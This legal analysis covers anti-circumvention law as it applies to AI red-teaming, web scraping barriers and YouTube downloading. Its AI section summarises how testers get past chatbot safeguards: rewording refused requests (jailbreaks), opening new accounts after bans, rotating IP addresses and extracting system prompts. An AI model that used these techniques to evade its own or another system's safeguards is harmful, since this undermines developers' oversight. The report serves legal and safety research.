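The security research exemption has been renewed in every round since 2015, so a refusal in 2030 seems unlikely. But researchers still can't rely on it for long projects. A university that begins a five-year study of voting machines in October 2027 will have an exemption for the first three years but won't know at the start whether it will have one for the last two.

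## Whether testing AI models for flaws is covered

Unlike the researcher who had the smart lock on her workbench, most outsiders who test AI models don't have a copy of the model. It runs on its developer's computers, and they use it over the internet as any customer does. This arrangement is called software as a service (SaaS). It changes the legal question, because someone testing whether a chatbot is biased usually has no file to decrypt.

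Some testers look for bias, such as different advice for people with different names. Others look for dangerous or illegal output, or for security holes, such as a way to read another customer's conversations. Testers mostly work by sending the model many requests, comparing the answers with the developer's published rules, rewording the requests the model refuses, and counting how often a reworded one succeeds. Researchers call a request that gets past a model's safeguards this way a jailbreak. One study that the U.S. Copyright Office considered in 2024 covered thirteen kinds of request that OpenAI's rules restricted, including fraud, hate speech and malware. Testers who publish usually shorten or withhold the harmful answers.

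They meet several kinds of barrier.

| Barrier | How it works | What testers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Users must register, accept the terms and log in. The company can suspend them. | Open another account or borrow a colleague's |
| Usage limit | The system rejects requests that come too fast or in too great a number. | Wait, or send requests from different network addresses |
| Filter | A separate program checks requests before the model receives them, or answers before the user sees them. | Reword the request |
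| Hidden instructions | The developer adds unseen text, called a system prompt, to each request to steer the answer. | Reword the request |
| Training | The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. | Reword the request, or train the model further where the company sells that service |
| Withheld or encrypted weights | The company keeps the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on its own servers or supplies them in encrypted form. | Usually study a different model, whose weights anyone can download |

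### The request for an AI exemption

In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked the Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported it as one of seven proposed classes in the round that ended in October 2024. Weiss proposed no wording and took no part in the hearings, so others made the case for the exemption: the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research; the bug-bounty company HackerOne; the group OpenPolicy; and academics including Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre.

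These supporters asked for a broader exemption than Weiss had, covering "trustworthiness" research on any AI system, including tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful output. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) reproduces their proposed wording, which took its safeguards from the existing exemption for security research, including the rule that researchers need either a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner or operator.

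Supporters of a separate exemption argued that it was needed because a model can discriminate without having any security flaw. The Justice Department's computer crime section, which prosecutes criminal cases under section 1201, agreed. It wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 that the security exemption already covered many kinds of research on AI models, but might not reach research "that falls outside of 'security' concerns". It recommended clarifying or amending the exemptions to protect good-faith research into bias and other harmful output. Senator Mark Warner also asked the Office to consider widening the security exemption, with clear signs of good faith as a condition.

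The opponents were ACT (an association of app developers), the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. They argued that the proposal was too broad, since manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions. They also said that the supporters had not identified the locks they needed to break, and seemed to be complaining about terms of service instead. Finally, they argued that the technology was too new for a rulemaking to settle questions that legislators were still considering.

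### The Register's reasons

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. Perlmutter considered only generative AI offered as an online service, because all the supporters' examples of obstructed research concerned services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. She also found that the proposed wording would not have helped the supporters. It required the operator's authorisation, but their problem was that operators refused to give it, and a researcher who has permission doesn't need an exemption.

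She then asked whether the barriers protected any copyrighted work. Some of the programs that make up an AI service are probably copyrighted, but the evidence did not show which of them a filter or usage limit protected, or whether testers ever reached them. It was also unsettled whether the models themselves are copyrighted. She left the point open, but sided with the supporters on whether the research was lawful, finding that all four fair-use factors favoured the testing if it amounted to copying.

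The proposal failed on causation because the Register found, for two reasons, that section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers.

The first was that a company controls its own service, whatever testing the law permits. It can suspend a tester's account, withdraw a model during an experiment, or stop showing data it used to show. She quoted a paper the supporters had cited, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024), which acknowledges that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions.

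The second was that the testers were probably not circumventing anything. She accepted that a login is a classic access control, and that hacking past one could violate section 1201. But the supporters described people logging in with valid credentials, perhaps on a new account after a ban. She noted that most trial courts have held that this is not circumvention. One was in California's Central District, where a judge wrote in 2023 that circumvention requires "some manipulation of the technological measure".

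Usage limits did not meet the definition of an access control, because they only require users to hold back. Waiting between requests is closer to obeying a limit than evading it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. The Register relied on a 2016 ruling from Indiana to assess changing network addresses. That case involved a website that blocked traffic from certain internet providers. The block did not effectively control access, because visitors could still reach the site through other providers.

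She treated filters, hidden instructions and training together as "guardrails". She reasoned that none of them requires a user to supply anything, because an almost unlimited variety of requests will pass. A jailbreak may defeat a guardrail's purpose, but as far as the evidence showed, it disables nothing and the system processes it like any other request. If the company then bans the tester, it is enforcing its terms.

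Finally, the evidence of harm was slight. In *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks, Deng and colleagues cut short their tests of Baidu's Chinese chatbot Ernie because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. This showed that suspensions hinder research, but the team did not write that section 1201 had deterred them, and they tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reported trouble. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that its system reproduced copyrighted images. He finished the work with two more accounts, though the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to warn users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The Register called Midjourney's threats vague and saw nothing in them about circumvention.

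More than 350 AI researchers and professionals had also signed an open letter about legal risks. The Hacking Policy Council reminded the Office that earlier rounds had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof. The Register agreed that supporters did not have to produce such evidence, but thought its absence mattered when the legal claim looked so doubtful. She added that an exemption might do harm by implying that similar testing outside its terms was unlawful.

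### Whether the refusal leaves testers safe

If the Register is right, testers are better off than they would be with an exemption, because conduct outside the ban needs no permission and so has no conditions to meet and no expiry date. The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office to say so if the barriers on its list were not technological measures. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* said the council was pleased to get that clarification, and HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* took a similar view.

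But the Register's opinion does not bind judges, and she wrote only that section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply, based on a record she considered thin. How much a tester can rely on her opinion depends on the barrier involved.

Her view of logins seems the safest. In *Actuate*, the Northern District of California, which covers OpenAI's home city of San Francisco, ruled that unauthorised use of a password may be circumvention. But the defendant in that case had allegedly handed out someone else's licence keys. A banned tester who opens a new account uses a login that the company issued to her, even if it would have refused had it known who she was. Borrowing a colleague's account is riskier.

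Her reasoning about guardrails is weaker, at least for filters, because it is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's decision on Warden, Blizzard's scan for bots. The court accepted Warden as an access control even though players supplied nothing, and a filter that scans each request and refuses some works in much the same way.

Testers have a better defence, which is that the filter may not control access to a copyrighted work. Warden controlled access to a live game in which Blizzard had copyright. A chatbot's filter controls access to an answer, and US copyright requires a human author, so a machine-written answer will often have no copyright. The company could argue that the filter controls access to its software instead, but the tester was already using the software when the filter blocked her request. NTIA, the agency the Register must consult, made this point about usage limits,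 which take effect only once the user has access.

The defence works less well for a system prompt, because people write system prompts and may own copyright in them. NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract one from a model trained not to reveal it would be circumvention, and it supported an exemption partly for that reason. This was the only activity on which it disagreed with the Register's reading of the ban. The Register replied that a jailbreak, as the exemption's supporters described it, probably circumvents nothing. Little case law supports either view. NTIA also responded to the argument that terms of service would stop the research anyway, saying that breaking a contract may have lighter consequences for a researcher than violating section 1201. A tester who publishes a long system prompt could also face an ordinary infringement claim.

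NTIA would also have dropped the requirement to get the operator's permission, which would have made the exemption useful. The Register had strong reservations about that, pointing out that testers would be running up costs on computers they had no legal right to use, which might make companies less able to offer free or cheap services. This is a serious objection to an exemption for testing on other people's servers, but it doesn't apply to testing on a device the researcher owns.

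The refusal leaves the clearest gap for devices. Suppose a researcher buys a doorbell camera with encrypted face-recognition software. She can show the camera photographs and record its mistakes without decrypting anything. But to find out why it makes more mistakes with some faces than with others, she may have to decrypt the program and the weights, which is plainly circumvention. Whether the weights have copyright is uncertain, since an automated process sets them, and if they don't, section 1201 does not protect them on their own. But the same encryption may well cover the camera's ordinary software, which does have copyright.

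The security exemption would let the researcher decrypt the camera's program to look for a hole that a burglar could use, but probably not to look for bias. NTIA had suggested reading "security flaw or vulnerability" to include biased or discriminatory output, but the Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to widen that exemption. The supporters in 2024 had offered no examples like this one, so the Register never ruled on such a case.

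If a model's weights never leave the company's servers, a tester would have to break into the servers to get them. The CFAA forbids this, and no exemption from section 1201 would make it legal.

Renewing the security exemption in 2027 would not close the gap, because a renewal cannot extend the exemption to research on bias. In 2024 the Register invited supporters of AI research to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was the obstacle. The case of a researcher who gave up on testing a locked device would be better evidence of that than another suspended chatbot account.

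### What a company can promise

AI companies could grant much of what testers want. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers commit to two safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would prevent its enforcement systems from blocking those people, and independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies. The technical safe harbour addresses the Register's point about suspensions. Independent review matters because a company that picks its own testers can exclude those it expects to be critical.

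A legal safe harbour can take testing outside section 1201 as well as protect testers from a lawsuit by the company. If the developer owns the copyright and authorises testers in advance to get past its safeguards, doing so is not circumvention. The same permission can make their access to its computers authorised under the CFAA, and the company can waive its own terms of service. It can also agree not to sue over a test program that a researcher publishes, which no temporary exemption can cover. The wording matters, however, because a general statement that a company welcomes research may not authorise anyone to get past a safeguard, and a promise limited to security flaws does not protect a tester looking for bias.

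A company can waive only its own rights. HackerOne told the Copyright Office that a model's developer might run a research programme, or a "bias bounty" that pays people who find bias, while businesses that build products on the model had made no such commitment. Someone who tests the model through a bank's website would also need permission from the bank and from anyone else whose software or content the same lock protects. Section 1203 lets "any person injured" by a violation sue.

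A company also cannot excuse a crime against somebody else. The Hacking Policy Council gave synthetic child abuse material as an example of harmful output, and a tester who tried to produce some could be prosecuted whatever the developer had agreed to. A company's promise does not bind prosecutors in any case, although its permission may mean that there was no circumvention or unauthorised access to charge.

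A company's promises to testers tend to come with conditions, such as acting in good faith or staying within a published scope. Without an outside reviewer, the company makes the initial decision on whether the tester met them. It can also withdraw a promise for future work. A tester who relied on the promise before then would have a strong defense to a lawsuit, provided she kept a copy of the terms in force when she ran her tests.

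## Whether website barriers against bots are locks

People who test online AI models usually have to log in first, but scrapers often don't, because much of what they collect is on pages that anyone can open. Scraping programs copy these pages much faster than a person could. Website owners first tried to stop this with hacking law and contract law, then turned to section 1201 after judges limited the use of those laws against scraping public pages.

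### Why website owners turned to section 1201

hiQ Labs collected the public profiles of LinkedIn members and sold employers analyses of them, including predictions of which employees were likely to leave. In 2017 LinkedIn blocked hiQ's programs and sent it a letter threatening claims under the CFAA, the DMCA and trespass law. hiQ sued first and won a preliminary order that made LinkedIn lift the block. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). The judges reasoned that a page open to the whole internet has no authorisation requirement to break. A scraper therefore probably does not violate the CFAA by reading such a page, even after the owner has told it to stay away.

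The judges added that website owners could still bring other claims, such as breach of contract. LinkedIn did, and later in 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. But hiQ had accepted that agreement, and many scrapers never accept one. In January 2024 Chen held that Meta's terms for Facebook and Instagram did not stop Bright Data, a data-collection company, from scraping public pages while logged out. That May another California judge, William Alsup, dismissed a similar suit by the social network X, holding that federal copyright law overrode X's state-law claims because X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged mostly to its users.

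Section 1201 avoids these difficulties. It applies even to people who have never agreed to anything, and Alsup's objection does not apply to it because it is a federal law in the same title as the Copyright Act. In *Reddit v. SerpApi*, for example, the judge dismissed Reddit's state claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law overrode them, but let most of its section 1201 claims go ahead. However, section 1201 requires the barrier to be a lock on a copyrighted work, and websites' barriers against bots vary a good deal in how well they meet that requirement.

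### Robots.txt

A robots.txt file is the weakest barrier. It lists the bots that a website's owner wants to keep out and the pages that bots should avoid. Many bots comply with it, but the file cannot stop a bot that ignores it.

Ziff Davis publishes CNET, IGN, Mashable and more than forty other titles, mostly without paywalls. It used robots.txt files to ask GPTBot, OpenAI's scraping program, to stay away. Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and circumvention, alleging that GPTBot took its articles anyway and that OpenAI used them to train its models. Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed the circumvention claim on 15 December 2025. He wrote that a robots.txt file does not control access to a page any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A bot can read the page without supplying information or going through any process, simply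 by "impertinently disregarding the request". Stein also held that ignoring the file would not be circumvention even if the file were a lock, because circumvention requires doing something that disables or voids the lock.

Ziff Davis then proposed a more damaging complaint, alleging that OpenAI had publicly encouraged websites to use robots.txt against GPTBot, found that obeying the files hindered its employees, and reconfigured the bot to ignore them. Stein refused the amendment three days later in a second *Opinion & Order* (2025). He reasoned that, by Ziff Davis's own account, the files worked only if a bot's maker chose to obey them. OpenAI may have broken its word, but it had disabled only a setting in its own program.

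Ziff Davis had relied on a 2007 Pennsylvania ruling, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey*, in which robots.txt counted as a technological measure. That case concerned the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages whose servers enforced websites' robots.txt files by blocking visitors from the pages the files excluded. The judge in that case also warned against treating robots.txt as a lock in general. The two rulings are consistent because both depend on whether anything enforces robots.txt.

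Stein's ruling does not settle what robots.txt means under other laws. Eric Goldman's blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* points out that the ruling rests on the particular wording of section 1201, although a scraper could cite it in a trespass or CFAA case to argue that the file is not a barrier. To Goldman, a law professor, using section 1201 against scraping at all felt "overreaching". OpenAI still has to answer the infringement claims, which concern the copying itself.

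### Blocking by IP address

A server can go further and refuse requests from particular IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices and networks on the internet. A bot at a blocked address gets no page. Few courts have decided whether such a block is an access control, but the 2016 Indiana ruling that the Register of Copyrights relied on when considering AI testers held that it was not.

A list of blocked addresses does not meet the statute's definition of an access control, because it turns some visitors away and lets everyone else in without requiring anything from them. An academic journal that admits only the addresses of subscribing universities would have a better argument that its barrier qualifies, since readers must connect from a particular network to see an article.

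Blocking IP addresses once carried more weight under the CFAA. In 2013 a federal judge in San Francisco held that 3Taps, a company that copied classified advertisements from Craigslist, could be liable for continuing after Craigslist had blocked its addresses and told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *hiQ* makes that holding hard to defend for public pages. In California, at least, a website that relies only on blocking addresses now has a weak claim under either the CFAA or anti-circumvention law.

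### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as typing a row of distorted letters. Ticketmaster used one to stop ticket brokers' programs from buying seats in bulk before the public could. RMG Technologies sold brokers software that got past it. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), Judge Audrey Collins of the federal court in Los Angeles granted a preliminary injunction against RMG. She held that the CAPTCHA was an access control, because a visitor had to type the letters to reach the page for buying tickets.

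Ticketmaster owned the copyrighted work, its web page, and had put up the barrier itself, so no one had to ask whether the owner had authorised the lock. These points have since caused trouble. The weakness in Ticketmaster's case was that the brokers wanted seats and had no interest in the text or layout of a web page. A ticket page is close to the Federal Circuit's example in *Chamberlain* of one copyrighted sentence locked inside a product.

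Collins also treated the CAPTCHA as a copy control, because programs that could not open the page could not copy it. The New York judge in Reddit's case rejected similar reasoning about SearchGuard in 2026. Loeb & Loeb report that he dismissed Reddit's claim under section 1201(b), which bans tools for defeating copy controls, because SearchGuard keeps visitors out but does not limit what they do with a page once they have it. His view is better because every access control prevents copying by the people it excludes. On Collins's reasoning, the bans on tools for defeating access controls and copy controls would cover much the same locks.

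### How SearchGuard works

SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated searches, is the most elaborate barrier that courts have considered. According to PPC Land's summary of the July 2026 order in Google's case, when a query comes from a source Google does not recognise, SearchGuard sends the browser a short program, called a challenge, that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser responds automatically, without the user noticing. Software that sends queries in bulk usually cannot respond, so SearchGuard denies it the results. The system also uses CAPTCHAs.

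Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025. Google said the system blocked SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi soon got around it by disguising automated queries as human ones. SerpApi, an Austin company with about 42 employees, sells the search results to other businesses.

SearchGuard has a much better claim to be an access control than robots.txt or a list of blocked addresses, because the server withholds the page until the browser completes a process. It closely resembles Warden, the scan for bots that the Ninth Circuit accepted as an access control. But Blizzard built Warden to protect a game it owned, whereas Google does not own most of the content in its search results.

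### Google's suit against SerpApi

Google's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 19 December, accused SerpApi of "free riding" and of misrepresenting its queries to bypass the system. Google said it bore the cost of answering billions of automated queries, and that SerpApi threatened its relations with the companies that license content to it.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026. Google had described its results as compilations of public information that are "often" accompanied by a Knowledge Panel, an information box which "may contain some copyrighted content". She took this to mean that some results pages contain copyrighted works and others do not. She permanently dismissed the claims about pages without copyrighted works, because SearchGuard could not be controlling access to a copyrighted work there. Pages with a licensed image in the panel did contain a copyrighted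 work, but Google had not alleged facts showing that the image's owner had authorised SearchGuard to protect it. Google argued that its licences to display the images implied this authorisation, but it had not described their terms, so she gave it 21 days to supply the missing facts.

Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August. According to SerpApi's *Google tried again. We're moving to dismiss their claims a second time*, Google dropped its arguments about Google Shopping and Google Maps and relied on licensed content, mainly images in Knowledge Panels. SerpApi also objected that the only works Google had identified were two photographs that were out of copyright. If so, Google had still not named any work that section 1201 protects. Google has so many licences that it should be able to find a better example, though naming one means disclosing more about its agreements.

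Google now pointed to four sources of permission:

- its licence from Reddit, reportedly worth about $60 million a year, which tells Google not to let third parties extract and sell the content
- an agreement with an unnamed "prominent licensing partner"
- an agreement with an unnamed "major content provider"
- its own Privacy Policy

Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four on 9 November 2026 (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026). She called the allegations about the licensing partner "bare and conclusory", and held that the Reddit licence did not show that copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. The Privacy Policy was the weakest of the four, because Google wrote it and so it cannot show that anyone else gave permission.

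The ruling means that Google had not alleged enough facts for a claim under this particular law. It does not make SerpApi's scraping lawful, as Schwartz (2026) stressed in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. The judge gave Google until 30 November to file a third complaint. If it did not, the case would end with prejudice, meaning that Google could not bring the same claims again. In early December, it was still unclear whether Google had filed the complaint.

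### Reddit's suit over the same barrier

Reddit had sued two months before Google did, naming SerpApi, two other suppliers of scraping services (Oxylabs and AWMProxy), and the AI company Perplexity. Reddit (2025) called the defendants' conduct "industrial-scale" circumvention of two layers of security, its own and Google's. The claims that Judge Paul Engelmayer considered in July 2026 concerned Google's security, because SerpApi had allegedly taken Reddit posts from Google's results pages. Reddit was therefore suing over a barrier that Google had built on its own website, and Reddit's users had written most of the posts behind it.

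Engelmayer let the section 1201(a) claims against both SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. He first had to decide whether the results contained any copyrighted work. SerpApi argued that snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each link, are too short for copyright. Engelmayer replied that the rule against copyrighting short phrases applies to names, titles and slogans of one to four words. He found that at least some of Reddit's snippets, which ran to several sentences, were plausibly creative enough to qualify.

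SerpApi also wanted proof that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard itself. Reddit's users own their posts but license them to Reddit under its user agreement, and Reddit's agreement with Google restricts how Google may use the content and requires it to guard against unauthorised access. Reddit (2026) replied in its brief that copyright owners do not need to help design or run a lock. Engelmayer agreed that a broad authorisation to control access was enough. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*, he thought it impractical to expect partners to rewrite their licences whenever a company introduces a new security method.

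The two cases compare as follows.

| | Google v. SerpApi | Reddit v. SerpApi |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gonzalez Rogers, Northern District of California | Engelmayer, Southern District of New York |
| Who ran SearchGuard | The plaintiff | Google, as the plaintiff's licensee |
| Works said to be behind it | Licensed content, mainly images in Knowledge Panels | Extracts from Reddit posts and comments |
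| Who owns those works | Google's licensors | Mostly Reddit's users, and Reddit for posts it wrote |
| Evidence that owners authorised the lock | Four claimed permissions, all rejected | User agreement and Google's licence, accepted at this stage |
| Result | Dismissed in July and November 2026 | Claims under section 1201(a) continue, claim under section 1201(b) dismissed |

### Where the two judges agree

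Although their rulings differed, the two judges agreed on several points. Both accepted that passing off automated queries as human ones can be circumvention, and so rejected SerpApi's defence that it merely visited a website. Both held that a company can sue without owning the copyright. Both also required a copyrighted work protected by SearchGuard and some authority from the work's owner, though neither required a contract naming SearchGuard. Gonzalez Rogers accepted in November that permission need not be in a written contract.

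Engelmayer thought that his ruling was compatible with the July order in Google's case, because Google had said only that it had licences, while Reddit had described what its licences required. That explanation was persuasive in July but has been less so since November, when Gonzalez Rogers found the Reddit licence insufficient even though Google had described it. The two judges have now reached opposite conclusions on claims that rely on the same agreement and the same lock.

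Reddit's additional evidence may explain this. Reddit could trace permission from the users who own the posts to itself, and from itself to Google. Google's licence showed what Reddit wanted, but Reddit does not own most of the posts. If so, the two rulings differ because the plaintiffs alleged different things, and Google could do better by also alleging the terms of Reddit's user agreement.

The link from users to Reddit is also the most doubtful part of Reddit's own case. A person who posts on Reddit gives it a licence to display the post and share it with partners. It is much less clear that she has also authorised Reddit and Google to lock the post against machines, and she may never have thought about it. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objected that users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not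 Reddit. Reddit can partly avoid the ownership problem by relying on posts it wrote itself, but these are a tiny share of the billions on its site.

A business that wants to use section 1201 against scrapers thus has a reason to write permissions into its contracts. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* advises that companies that license data may be in a stronger position if they document their partners' security duties. But a publisher that owns its articles would have an easier case than Google or Reddit, since it needs nobody else's permission. If Ziff Davis had checked every visitor's browser before sending an article, it could easily have alleged both a copyrighted work and the copyright owner's authority.

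Google also has to emphasise how much of its results pages belongs to other people, which is awkward because Google itself collects and displays that material in bulk and faces criticism for using it in AI-written answers. Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Ars Technica that Google had "talked themselves into a little bit of a corner".

### Can a page that anyone may read be locked?

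SerpApi's most basic objection applies to both suits. Anyone with a browser can open a Google results page for free and without an account. SerpApi argued that SearchGuard does not control access to anything if it lets every human through "seamlessly". SerpApi's *Reddit's lawsuit is a dangerous attempt to expand platform power* drew on the Lexmark printer case and compared SerpApi's conduct to reading in a library.

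Engelmayer replied by comparing SearchGuard to a face-recognition system on a house's front door that opens only for residents. Nobody would call the house unlocked because residents walk in without effort, and in the same way SearchGuard does not leave the page "freely readable" just because people get through it easily.

The comparison with Lexmark is weak because the printer's owner could read the program without going through the handshake, whereas everyone who opens a results page, human or not, has to get through SearchGuard. A person's browser completes the process without her noticing, but the definition of an access control does not require her to notice.

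The analogy is also imperfect because a face-recognition lock keeps a stranger out of the house entirely, while SearchGuard only restricts how someone reads a page. The employee who wrote SerpApi's software can open a browser and read any page that the software fetches, and Google does not object. A closer comparison would be a public garden that admits anyone on foot but has a gate too narrow for lorries. The gate is a real barrier, and a driver who removes it has done something wrong, but it would be odd to call the garden locked.

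Engelmayer probably has the better argument about the statute's wording, which requires a process between the visitor and the work but does not require that the process exclude anyone. SerpApi has the better argument about the statute's purpose, because the House committee had a locked room in mind, and nobody needs to break in to read a book on display. SerpApi (2026) argued in its second motion against Google that the DMCA is not a general law against scraping. Neither judge has treated it as one, but Engelmayer's reading would make it work like one for any website whose pages contain original writing and whose owner has arranged the right permissions.

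SerpApi may have another argument based on Lexmark, this one about the works themselves. People can read many of the Reddit posts in Google's results on Reddit's own site, without passing SearchGuard. If Reddit left those posts open to bots too, SearchGuard would block only one of two ways to reach them. Reddit says it has its own measures against scraping, so the argument would depend on how well those work, a question of evidence that neither court has reached.

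### What this means for journalists and researchers

The companies in these suits sell or buy data in bulk, but journalists and academics also scrape websites. Writing for EFF in October, Stoltz (2026) argued in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that checking facts and gauging public opinion now depend on analysing more online material than anyone could read. In Stoltz's view, companies that hold public data are closing off the open web to profit from the AI industry's demand for that data, and Reddit's suit threatens research unrelated to training AI. Masnick made a similar point in Techdirt, that tolls aimed at AI companies also lock out everybody else.

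A researcher's legal risk depends on what she collects and how. If she records the prices of a thousand products from a shop's website that has only a robots.txt file, she has not circumvented anything under Stein's reasoning, and prices are facts that copyright does not protect. Her risk is still fairly low if the shop uses a system like SearchGuard, since Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims over results with no copyrighted content. Some risk remains because Ticketmaster won by claiming copyright in the page itself.

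Now suppose she studies public opinion and uses software that passes for a human visitor to collect fifty thousand forum posts. The posts are original writing, the disguise can be circumvention according to both judges, and the forum may have contracts like Reddit's. Fair use might well excuse her copying, but in the Second Circuit it does not excuse circumvention. The existing exemption for text and data mining would not help either, because it covers only films and electronic books that a university owns or has licensed without a time limit. Opinion research of the sort Stoltz mentions is therefore at more risk than research on prices.

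A researcher could ask for permission or use an official service, but these options are shrinking. According to Novaknown, Google's Custom Search service allows at most 10,000 queries a day, is closed to new customers and will shut on 1 January 2027, and Google's interface for searching the full web is open only to partners. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes allegations that Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant lost access to Reddit on 1 July 2024 while Google kept it. If these unproven allegations are right, a researcher who wants to search Reddit has to use Google, which paid for access and blocks automated queries.

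The platforms answer that openness depends on limits. When Google sued, a Reddit spokesperson said that people who scrape without permission are turning the internet's openness "against itself", PYMNTS reported. According to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*, Reddit's chief legal officer called the trade "data laundering" because scrapers who cannot get posts from Reddit take them from Google. Perplexity called the suit a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations over data with Google and OpenAI. Reddit can point out that it sells licences, and that a company that takes the posts for free undercuts those that pay.

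Reddit's argument about deleted posts, which Engelmayer accepted when he ruled on standing, is stronger than its argument about money. Reddit can require Google to remove a deleted post, but it has no such power over a scraper that has kept a copy. The same concern applies to academic collections, although university ethics rules often limit what researchers may keep. But section 1201 is a poor way to protect users' privacy, since it covers only posts original enough for copyright and does nothing about deleted posts that somebody copied by hand.

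Neither Google nor Reddit has sued a journalist or an academic in these cases, and a platform that did so would gain little money and a lot of bad publicity. But security researchers' experience suggests that a threatening letter may be enough to deter journalists and academics. Nothing in Engelmayer's ruling distinguishes a reporter's software from SerpApi's. A reporter's safest course is to open the pages in an ordinary browser and copy the posts by hand, which is practical only for a small number of posts.

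## Access control or copy control in the YouTube cases

Google also owns YouTube, where anyone may watch a public video but the ordinary player page has no button for saving the file. AI companies have allegedly downloaded these files in bulk to train models that generate video and music, and the owners of the recordings have sued them under section 1201.

These suits depend on whether YouTube's lock controls access or copying, because the ban on the act of circumvention covers only access controls. Suppose a teacher downloads a public video to show in a classroom without internet. If the lock only controls copying, the copyright owner has to sue her for infringement, and she has a good fair use defence. If it controls access, the owner can sue her for circumvention, and she may have no defence.

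### Why creators sue over the lock

Most of the suits come from people who make YouTube videos for a living. They could sue for infringement, but the owner of an American work generally has to register it with the Copyright Office first. An owner who registers after the copying began usually cannot recover statutory damages for it. A creator with hundreds of videos may have registered none of them. Section 1201 does not require registration and provides its own statutory damages, as the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World points out.

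Statutory damages for circumvention could be very large because the law counts them per act, rather than per work as it does for infringement. According to NVIDIA's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the creators who sued the company alleged "millions of individual downloads" and called each one "a separate circumvention event". At $200 to $2,500 an act, a million downloads would bring damages of $200 million to $2.5 billion.

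Creators also hope to avoid arguing about fair use, which may excuse training an AI model but does not excuse circumvention in the Second Circuit. The circumvention claim suits a class action because the same lock protects every video, so nobody has to examine how a company used each one. Chambers counted more than twenty suits by May 2026, including some over other web data.

Record companies first sued the music generators Suno and Udio for infringement and added circumvention claims later. In May 2025, in answer to a written question from the labels, Suno disclosed that it had downloaded its training audio from YouTube with the free tools youtube-dl and yt-dlp. A circumvention claim gives the labels a fallback if a court finds the training to be fair use.

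### What the court papers say about the lock

The technical measure at issue in most of these cases is YouTube's "rolling cipher". *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) summarises the labels' account of how it works. Every video has a visible web address, which opens the page with the video player, and a hidden one, which leads to the file that the player plays. They say YouTube encrypts the hidden address with an algorithm that changes periodically, to prevent or inhibit downloading.

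An older description comes from Yout, a Connecticut company whose website lets people save YouTube videos. Yout said that YouTube sends the browser a small program, which the browser runs to calculate a "signature value", and that the browser sends this value back to start the stream. Yout said its own software did exactly the same. It also denied that any of this was encryption and said YouTube required no password or secret key.

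The descriptions differ because both come from complaints, and each plaintiff describes the technology in the way that helps its case. YouTube is not a party to Yout's case and has not explained its technology to the court. Even on the labels' account, YouTube encrypts only the address of the recording. A defendant could therefore deny that it had decrypted "an encrypted work", and the labels would then have to argue that it had avoided or bypassed the measure.

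### The case that it only stops copying

NVIDIA's motion sets out the defendants' argument most fully.

1. The act ban covers access controls. Congress left copy controls out of it so that people could go on copying for fair use.
2. An access control guards a work, meaning the sounds and pictures themselves. A data file only carries the work.
3. Everybody already has access to the work. Anyone can watch for nothing, and YouTube's terms have each creator license other users to view the videos through the service.
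4. A measure that lets people watch but stops them keeping a permanent copy therefore controls copying.
5. Getting past it does not violate the act ban, so the creators have to prove infringement.

The third step is weaker than it looks. The licence NVIDIA quotes covers access "through the Service", which suggests that creators authorised people to watch in YouTube's player, not to fetch the file some other way. In the Ninth Circuit, where NVIDIA's case is, permission to view a work does not include permission to circumvent the technology protecting it.

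### The case that it controls access

The plaintiffs start from the statute's definition.

1. A measure controls access if, in ordinary use, people have to go through a process to reach the work, with the owner's authority.
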